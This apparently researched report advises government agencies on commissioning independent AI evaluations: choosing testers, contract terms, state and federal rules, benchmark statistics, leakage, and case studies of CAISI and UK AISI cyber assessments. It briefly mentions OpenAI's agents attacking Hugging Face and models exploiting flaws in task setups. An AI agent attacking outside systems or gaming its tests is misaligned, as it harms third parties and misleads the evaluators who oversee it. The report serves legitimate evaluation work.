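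The criterion about incentives needs adjusting for this third case, because a government body can have a conflict of interest too. A welfare department that has spent three years and a large budget on a system wants it to work, and so does the minister who announced it. Thurnherr and colleagues treat publicly accountable government bodies as the answer to conflicts of interest, but here the tester should be independent of the department as well as the vendor. An audit office, an inspectorate or another ministry could commission the test, with the department supplying records and staff time.

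Whoever commissions a test should define exactly what the result will cover. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer or a family of models. The record should identify the version, the permitted uses, the people affected, the data, the human decision-makers and anything the testers left out. A result from one police force would then not transfer automatically to another. The paper's authors work for organisations in the evaluation field that may gain from more frequent testing, but the argument is sound, because a change of threshold or workflow can alter who gets stopped or refused even if the software stays the same.

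### The candidates

The table gives general tendencies. An agency should check each one against the team it is considering, because a famous institution may have only two people who can do the job.

| Body | Expertise | Clearance | Speed | Cost | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC or national laboratory | Weapons, defence, secure computing | Routine | Quick under an existing contract, slow without one | High | Depends on its government sponsor |
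| National measurement institute | Repeatable measurement and uncertainty | Sometimes | Moderate to slow | Moderate | May share the government's policy goals |
| University | Particular fields, languages, new methods | Rare | Often slow | Low to moderate | Industry grants and access |
| Non-profit evaluator | Frontier models and agents | Some staff | Quick | Moderate, sometimes met by donors | Needs developers' cooperation |
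| Commercial firm | Audits and large volumes of testing | Some firms | Quick | Moderate to high | Wants repeat business |

National laboratories are the obvious choice when the test itself would be dangerous if misused. The US nuclear security agency and the Energy Department's laboratories have worked with Anthropic to assess nuclear risks from its models and to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations. But outsiders can check very little of such work. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) also works mainly for its sponsor, so a welfare department cannot simply hire one.

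A measurement institute is better suited to a question with a stable, numerical answer. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned Britain's National Physical Laboratory to test whether their facial recognition software was equally accurate for different demographic groups. The laboratory's staff were a good choice for this test because they specialise in error rates, but they have no special authority on whether the police should scan crowds at all.

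Universities are best suited to tests that require years of expertise in a field. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, commissioned Stanford researchers to evaluate a tool that helps staff screen reports of child abuse and neglect. Academics also have professional reasons to publish. This helps a government that wants public evidence, but it rules many of them out of classified work.

METR, a non-profit, has investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few small organisations could have paid for these themselves. METR also had to work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Even a well-regarded evaluator can therefore depend heavily on the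 company it is investigating, although this does not show that METR's findings were wrong.

Commercial firms appear to offer the most capacity. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Many may never have tested a frontier model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, so being in the market is weak evidence that a firm is competent.

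### What became of the Scale AI agreement

Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data, was an early test of whether a government could delegate evaluations to a firm. The Defense Department gave it a one-year contract in 2024 to devise ways of testing large language models. In February 2025, under a separate deal, the US AI Safety Institute made it the first third-party evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

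Under the 2025 agreement, the institute and Scale's research laboratory would jointly develop tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then have Scale test its model once and share the results with institutes around the world. Scale AI argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities, which would be unlikely to keep up with demand.

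Developers could decide whether to take part and whether to show the institute their results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a model with poor results from one that Scale never tested, so they cannot judge how much the arrangement achieved. A government that needs the evidence for a decision should not accept terms that leave these choices to developers.

Scale was reasonably independent of the big developers in February 2025, but in June Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the firm and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Contracts with commercial testers should require notice of any change in ownership and let the agency end the contract and take the test materials with it.

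### Outside experts in the EU

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of experts to support the Act's enforcement. Its members must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations of interests. The panel can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk and help it develop evaluation methods. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. National authorities may call on the panel too, and may have to pay a fee.

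Stan reports that 60 experts were appointed to the panel in June 2026. They can judge whether a test is sensible, but they cannot replace a laboratory that writes the code, runs the model and checks thousands of answers.

The AI Office can buy that labour. In 2025 it invited tenders worth about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety, in lots that included chemical and biological risks, cyber offence and loss of control. A tender lets the AI Office choose and pay the tester, whereas in product assessments providers pay the notified bodies. The think tank interface wants the AI Office and member states to go further, using grants and competitions to build a market of assessors, and to expand governments' own capacity.

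Outside experts will need good access to be useful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft Commission rules that would extend evaluators' access to include model weights and everything a provider's own employees can use.

Article 84 applies to high-risk systems outside the AI Office's remit. It requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which would test systems at the request of national market surveillance authorities, develop methods of analysis and give independent technical advice. A small country could then get a policing or recruitment tool tested without building its own laboratory. The article sets no deadline for designation, so an authority should ask the Commission whether a structure exists for its field, and what it charges, before planning a test around one.

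### Terms that protect independence

Payment causes the most familiar problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluators usually get access because a frontier company invites or hires them, and the company controls the terms either way. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that evaluators who rely on repeat business will be tempted to give favourable assessments. A government that commissions a test should pay its full cost, including computing. Free credits from a developer save public money, but the developer can usually withdraw them.

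The agency should also select the tester. If a vendor must pay, it can pay the agency or a common fund, so that it never chooses who examines its product. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier companies' industry body, start a fund to which those companies would contribute. A pool weakens the tie between one company and one assessor, but it does much less to limit the industry's collective influence unless somebody outside the industry decides who gets the money.

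The agency should set the question and let the tester choose the method. The vendor can correct factual errors and point out secrets, but it should not be able to remove a test because it is embarrassing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a developer, recommends an agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection. The security terms might cover staff vetting, company-managed devices and logs of evaluators' activity. They could also govern where evaluators keep their notes, but giving the developer too much control over those notes could undermine the assessment.

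Time limits can ruin a test even if no one interferes with it. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding very short turnaround times. The testing period should start when the tester has working access, not when the parties sign the contract. If a login fails for ten days, the deadline should move ten days later.

By default, the tester should be free to publish after a fixed period unless the agency identifies a specific passage that would cause harm. The published version should say what kind of material is missing and why. Leaving these terms until the results arrive is risky. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges similar to those of employees, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings soon followed.

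Legal protection matters most to small organisations. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that testers unsure of their liability may accept exploitative contracts, and suggest that institutes could take on some of that liability for a few years. The contract should at least say that authorised attempts to break a system do not breach its terms of use.

A good tester also needs to be available for later versions. Open Philanthropy, a large donor, expected the evaluation grants in its 2025 call to last six months to two years and range from $200,000 to $5 million. Government systems often stay in use much longer and are updated repeatedly. Agencies should budget for repeat tests from the start and keep the test code, scoring rules and records, while protecting any held-back test data.

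Long relationships make people comfortable with each other. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotation to reduce familiarity and capture, but a new team has to learn the system again. One compromise is to keep the same organisation for several rounds, change the people who lead the work, and occasionally have a rival organisation check it.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to turn some of these terms into a common standard for independent evaluations. The standard, AEF-1 (2025), sets minimum conditions for an individual evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum planned its launch event around the standard's release, with speakers from METR, the research laboratory Transluce, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

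According to Adan and colleagues' summary of AEF-1, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally have access to its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time for a thorough assessment. They must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. AEF-1 also covers transparency about methods, so that readers can see how the evaluators reached their conclusions.

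An agency can use these conditions as a checklist before signing and again when the report arrives. It will have to add details that suit the job, such as the number of weeks or the computing budget, because a term like "sufficient time" is hard to enforce if the vendor disagrees about how much time is sufficient.

AEF-1 applies to a particular evaluation and, as Adan and colleagues observe, presupposes an evaluator with enough access to carry it out. A team could meet every condition in March and have no access to the model in September, so the agency needs a separate clause on continued access. The agency also needs to assess the team's competence itself, because a tester with complete freedom can still choose a bad method.

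### What the states have enacted

American states have started to regulate third-party AI testers. Most of the new laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. California's governor signed two such laws on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

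California's *SB 813*, in the text published by GovBuddy (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. It must be independent of the company in its operations and management. Every year it must report on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. It may redact sensitive material in its report but must explain the redaction where possible and keep the full version for five years.

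These are sensible rules, but no developer has to use an IVO. The payment rule stops an assessor's fee from depending on any one result, but the assessor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.

An earlier version of the bill would have given companies a strong reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that version created a presumption that a developer had exercised reasonable care if a designated private body had certified its model, and a claimant would have had to overcome that presumption in court. Under the enacted law, an audit is only relevant to such a case and does not decide it. This makes certification less attractive to developers, but also gives them less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

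California's companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Kalkar and colleagues give 2029 as the deadline for auditors to register, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the law bars unregistered people and firms from offering or conducting AI audits. A tester planning work in the state should check whether the job is a covered audit, which SB 813 defines as one that examines controls needed for compliance with state law. A pure capability test might fall outside that definition.

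Illinois went further in July 2026 by making audits compulsory. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that, from 2028, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an outside auditor to check their compliance annually. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law guarantees demand for auditors but doesn't make them independent of the developers that hire them.

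Connecticut chose a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess systems against standards it sets. Virginia ordered a study. Kalkar and colleagues complain that the enacted and proposed schemes centre on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. That is a fair criticism of Illinois's law, but California's definition of AI is broad enough to cover a hospital's scheduling tool. None of these laws yet gives an agency buying a welfare system next year a list of competent testers.

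### Two federal proposals

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan Liu, objects that the executive order on frontier models lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a "covered" model and decide which models meet it. Liu wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. She suggests centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

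Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That addresses start-up costs better than delay. If the FFRDC needs ten of the government's 30 days with a model, either the agencies lose time or the assessor must work alongside them from the first day. The centres' staff may also be busy with other projects.

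Liu's argument about capture is only partly right. FFRDCs do not depend on the developers whose models they would assess, but they already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmarking, which is one of her reasons for recommending them. An assessor that hopes to keep those agencies as customers may hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. Written reasons for each disagreement, with copies to an inspector general or a congressional committee, would make the arrangement more credible.

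The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a more ambitious approach, in which a federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could no longer choose its own auditor. This addresses the weakness in the Illinois and California laws more directly than any ban on tying auditors' pay to the results of their audits.

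The opt-in fee is the weak point because a company that expects a bad audit can stay out, and members could threaten to leave if the clearinghouse became too strict. Government customers could reduce this problem by buying only from companies that take part. Political actors could also capture the clearinghouse. Garcia and Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies more open to partisan influence, yet their clearinghouse would operate under direct government oversight.

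The clearinghouse would take time and money. California's agency estimated that an earlier plan only to enrol auditors and handle complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). A national body that also assigned and financed audits would probably cost more. It would also need standards before it could accredit anyone, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If the clearinghouse set detailed requirements too early, it might accredit firms that carefully follow a poor method.

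Neither proposal would immediately increase the number of people who can test a frontier model. FFRDCs would draw on specialists whom the defence agencies already use, and a clearinghouse would assign work to much the same small group of auditors. Steady fees might attract new entrants over several years. In the meantime, high accreditation costs could drive out university teams and small non-profits, which often have the unusual language or field knowledge a government needs. Provisional accreditation for a single kind of test would be a cheaper way to let them in.

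Agencies could try the clearinghouse's best idea without waiting for Congress. Several of them could agree on a shared list of testers, pay into one budget and let an office with no stake in the purchase assign each job. They would soon find out whether enough good testers were available.

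## Building and running a benchmark

Most benchmarking mistakes happen before anyone runs a model, when testers pick tasks that have little to do with the decision the benchmark is meant to inform, or afterwards, when someone treats a small difference in scores as real.

In January 2026, CAISI opened a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as meant for technical staff at organisations that test AI, with three parts that cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft with *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators.

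A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers the planning of any AI assessment, with or without a benchmark. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation first says what it needs to know, then chooses measures and builds the test, then runs it, and finally works out what the results mean for its decision. Both NIST drafts are voluntary, and TEVV-Athlon has no standard list of tests for a system to pass.

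### From a decision to a set of tasks

Suppose a benefits office is deciding whether to buy one of two models that read claim files and tell caseworkers what evidence is missing. The office could test whether a model spots missing evidence in housing claims as reliably as an experienced caseworker, but "the model understands benefits law" is too vague to test.

The agency has to write this claim itself, because only the agency knows what it will do with the answer. The agency should also say which kind of error is worse, because a single accuracy score counts both kinds equally. A false alarm might take up ten minutes of a caseworker's time, while a missed document might delay someone's rent by a month.

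The next problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what its users think it measures. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, gives the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy on maths problems when the claim is about mathematical reasoning. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it tested a model with a multiple-choice exam on the regulations, since its real files contain bad scans and letters that contradict each other. The International Network also advises measuring sub-skills separately. If a model fails on a file, the office will want to know whether the model misread the scan or misapplied the rule, because a better scanner would fix only the misreading.

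Testers should look for an existing benchmark before writing one, and read some of its questions. They should also check that it isn't saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high to be told apart. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is close to this point. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), five models scored between 90% and 96% on it, with standard errors of about two points.

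No public benchmark is likely to match the office's claim files, so its tester would have to write new tasks. Experienced caseworkers could pick 30 past files and write ten questions with answers for each, giving 300 tasks. A second group should answer the questions without seeing the first group's answers. Where the two groups disagree, the question may be badly worded or the rule may be unclear, and the tester needs to find out which before marking a model's answer wrong.

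The second group's answers can also serve as a human baseline if these caseworkers have their usual reference materials and time limits. If caseworkers score 65%, a system's score of 72% is better than it looks. The baseline also needs a margin of error, especially if only three or four people supply it. If the office plans to keep caseworkers in charge, it should also measure how well they do with the software, since people may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. An outside body is well placed to collect these baselines because it can promise staff that their managers won't see individual scores.

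### Drawing out a model's best performance

The same model can do well or badly on the same questions depending on how testers set it up. CAISI ran its maths tests of GLM-5.2 with a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai. The prompt only asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, but without it the scores were 5–10% lower, a bigger gap than many of the differences between models that buyers care about.

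Testers call the work of finding a good setup for a model "elicitation". How far they should take it depends on the decision the test will inform. In a security test, they want to measure the most the model can do, because an attacker will have weeks to experiment. A benefits office wants to know how the model performs with the prompt, settings and budget the office will use, so a score that takes an expert a month of tuning would mislead it.

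Testers who tune a prompt until its score rises may only be fitting it to those particular questions. The International Network calls failing to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests a three-way split: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the last set until tuning is finished.

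With 300 tasks, this rule would leave only 60 to 90 for the final score and widen the margin of error to between 9 and 11 points. The International Network notes that the number of tasks in the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage. The office would do better to keep all 300 tasks for the final test and write a few dozen extra ones for tuning. The extra tasks should come from different claim files, because tuning a prompt on half the questions about a file effectively tunes it on the other half too.

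How a model is hosted can also affect its test results. A provider may limit how much text a model can read or run a compressed version to save money. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because that seemed to be what Z.ai served to its own users, then reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check for errors. Testers can also do small trial runs and read the transcripts to catch refusals, formatting errors and models that exploit flaws in a task's setting before spending the whole budget.

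### Scoring the answers

A simple program can check the answers to some tasks. For open-ended answers, testers increasingly use a second model as a judge, as the UK institute does. This is fast and cheap, but the judge makes mistakes, and it made a great many in some languages in the institutes' joint tests. A judge may also give higher scores to long or confident answers, which helps some models more than others.

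Human experts should mark a random sample of the answers so that testers can correct the automated judge's overall score. If the judge passes 80% of 1,000 answers, but in a sample of 100 it passes 82 and the experts pass 75, its pass rate is about seven points too high and a better estimate is 73%. Prediction-powered inference is a more general form of this correction. The corrected estimate's margin of error depends heavily on how many answers the experts mark, so having the judge mark another 5,000 would barely reduce it.

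When testers run each task several times, they also have to decide how to score the attempts. They can average the results, or count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. Pass@k suits a security test because a hacker can keep trying. It would greatly overstate the performance of the benefits software, since a claimant gets one decision and nobody knows which of the attempts was right.

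### What a gap of four points means

The first model gets 72% of the 300 tasks right and the second gets 68%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the first model this is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 300), or 2.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 points.

To judge the gap between two independent samples, the tester adds the squares of the two standard errors and takes the square root. The result here is 3.7 points, so the gap has a margin of error of about 7.3 points. A 4-point gap is well within that margin, so it isn't statistically significant. An office that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gap would need about 2,050 tasks for each model.

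But the tasks aren't independent, because if a messy file confuses a model, it will probably get several questions about that file wrong. The within-group correlation, *r*, measures this effect. It is 0 if success on one question doesn't help predict success on the others in the file, and 1 if the model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. For *n* tasks in groups of *m*, the effective sample size is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.2, 300 tasks in groups of 10 have an effective sample size of 300 / 2.8, or about 107, and the margin on the first model's score rises from 5 points to about 8.5.

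This should affect how the office spends its money. Writing ten more questions about each of the 30 existing files would add 300 questions but raise the effective sample from 107 to only 125. Writing the same number of questions about 30 new files, ten for each, would raise it to 214.

Comparing the models task by task can make the result more precise. Both models answered the same questions, so a hard question lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect. Suppose both models are right on 195 tasks and both wrong on 75, while only the first is right on 21 and only the second on 9. The tasks on which they agree contribute nothing to the gap. The standard error of the gap is now √(30 − 12²/300) / 300, or 1.8 points, so the margin of error is just over 3.5 points and the gap of 4 points becomes significant.

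The benefit depends on how similar the models are. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 126 tasks, and the margin would return to 7.3 points. Grouping still matters, because if most of the first model's 21 wins come from two files, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The tester should calculate the gap separately for each of the 30 files and base the margin on how much those gaps vary.

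All these margins treat the 300 tasks as a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a single score can conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, so the only uncertainty comes from variation in a model's answers between runs, and the simple formula gives a margin that is too wide. Generalized accuracy is performance on all questions similar to those in the benchmark, and it needs a wider margin because the testers might have picked different ones. The benefits office needs generalized accuracy because it cares about next year's claims. No formula can show whether its 30 files resemble those claims.

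Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty. They rely on more assumptions than a simple average, but when they fit the data well, they give similar scores with narrower margins of error.

Repeated runs can also show what kind of errors a system makes. NIST's summary, *New Report*, states that a group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. When questions were repeated, the models were more consistent on the table problems and more likely to get the same logic problem right once and wrong the next time. If there is a type of case the software consistently gets wrong, an office can send those cases to a person, but it can't do this with errors that come and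 go. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that reliability should be an objective in its own right.

Readers can sometimes check the assumptions behind a published standard error. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on 285 hacking challenges, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The simple formula for independent tasks gives the same figure. If some of the challenges are variations on the same trick, the true uncertainty about general hacking ability is larger.

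### Reporting, and where outside help matters most

A score is hard to interpret without the details of how the testers got it. The International Network advises keeping full logs of the model's answers and the judge's marks, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also advises recording the settings that testers tried and abandoned, because readers otherwise can't tell how many setups the testers tried before the one they reported.

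Marks, a risk consultant, worries about managers who see a pass and stop asking questions. He notes that NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can become less useful when it is made a target. For example, if a benefits office pays its vendor a bonus for every extra point on the benchmark, the score will probably rise, but the software may not improve.

The agency should lead at the start and end of the process, since it owns the decision. An outside body adds most in the middle, by writing and guarding the tasks, collecting human baselines and checking the automated judge. Vendors have a motive to be lenient at these steps, and few agencies have the skills to do them alone. Outsiders add less by running the software, because free tools such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot handle much of that. UK AISI has also released optstop, a tool that ends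 a run once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Testers should set the required precision in advance so they aren't tempted to stop when their preferred model is ahead.

### Leaked questions and held-back test data

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and public benchmarks are on the web, so test questions can leak into training data by accident. The questions may also turn up in a forum where students discuss them, or in a vendor's logs from an earlier test. Training on near copies of the questions can have a similar effect to training on the questions themselves.

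Testers usually guard against leaked questions by holding back test data that developers never see. This makes the score more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check, because they can't look for badly written questions or wrong answers. A second body can do that checking under a confidentiality agreement. Testers can also divide one pool of questions at random, publish half and hold back the rest. If a model later does much better on the public half, leakage is a likely reason. A gap between a public benchmark and an unrelated private one is weaker evidence of leakage, since the private one may be harder.

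NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme in which organisations can offer data for use as tests and developers can volunteer models. NIST keeps the test data private, runs the models on them and publishes the results. It treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret. The first three subjects are quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the initial focus is on large models that handle both images and text.

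Through AITE, an agency can supply data from its own work and learn how several models perform on it without running the test itself. The agency would still need legal authority to share any personal records, and it could not make a particular vendor take part. The programme is still small. It began testing in summer 2026, and in the first of four planned phases NIST will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models. NIST warns that results on AITE's tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks.

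### Keeping both the model and the test secret

AITE requires the developer to give its model to NIST. Many developers of closed models would refuse to give theirs to an ordinary tester, because a stolen copy could put them out of business. But if the tester sends its questions to the developer instead, the developer sees the test.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a way around this. The non-profit's PySyft software coordinated tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware designed to hide data even from whoever operates the machine. Google DeepMind supplied the model, the testers supplied their prompts, and PySyft managed each party's submissions and approvals before running the test.

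Two testers tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights, while Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried this approach in 2024, but they used GPT-2, an old public model, and public data, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

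The method replaces trust in the other party with trust in the hardware and software. In these pilots the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on the enclave to keep out the company whose model they were testing. They would also need proof that the model inside was the one customers use. Elicitation involves many small changes, so requiring both sides to approve the code could make the process slow.

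CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) describes a research agreement, signed in March, under which CAISI and OpenMined will study ways to run evaluations when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. CAISI expects the work to inform voluntary standards, including ones for measuring how AI affects productivity. If these methods work well enough, an agency could test a vendor's model on real case files without giving the vendor the files.

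### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, reported scores as percentages, and compared the model with two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
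| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

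On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI judged V4 similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 did much worse than the leading American models on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and on the ARC puzzles, which only a few outside parties may have seen. This could be a sign of leakage in the public tests, but V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 describes as public.

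CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method adapted from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)). CAISI converted ability to a scale on which every 400 additional points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

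Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models, object that three benchmarks explain the large gap. V4 attempted only part of the hacking set, and CAISI extrapolated the rest. PortBench is private. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI scored the answers differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI's weighting strengthens this objection. It gives each of the five fields equal weight, and the hacking set and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only one of the nine tests in their field. Together with PortBench, they carry about half the weight.

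Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI's elicitation. CAISI gave the models a simple agent setup with a fixed budget, while developers train their models to work inside fuller coding tools. They mention that the software project Bun was ported to another programming language with a million lines of changes, although benchmark scores suggest models struggle with this kind of work. They also cite a rival index from the research group Epoch AI that puts the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to seven months. Brand wrote most of this criticism, and Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

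CAISI can reasonably answer some of this. It committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it didn't choose tests because V4 failed them, and a private test is the obvious way to look for leakage. But committing to a set in advance doesn't make it balanced, and CAISI had not yet released a full description of PortBench at publication. The evidence that V4 was behind is good, but the eight-month figure depends a lot on which tests CAISI counted and how it weighted them. A buyer might care more about cost, and V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

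### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI had much less time with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. It covers only hacking and compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models, which the testers ran with system-level safeguards switched off.

The first test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code, while the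 leading American models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

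The choice of tests limits what these results can support. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. ExploitBench is public and uses software flaws that date from after 2023, so some models may have trained on discussions of those flaws. Each attempt at the network attack was limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which could hold back a model that needs more tokens to get equally far. The simulated network had no active defenders.

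Hacking scores may also be a poor guide to Kimi's general ability. US officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that if this is true, those outputs would have contained few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's safeguards block such requests. Kimi could then be far behind the American models on this test but close to them on ordinary work.

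UK AISI's broader cyber tests put open models four to seven months behind, a smaller gap than the eight months CAISI found for DeepSeek V4. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks. Scores on the same benchmark can also differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own July assessment and 24.4% in the joint one, a larger difference than the standard error of 0.9 points would suggest. Testers should therefore rerun the comparison models under the same conditions rather than copy old scores into a new table.

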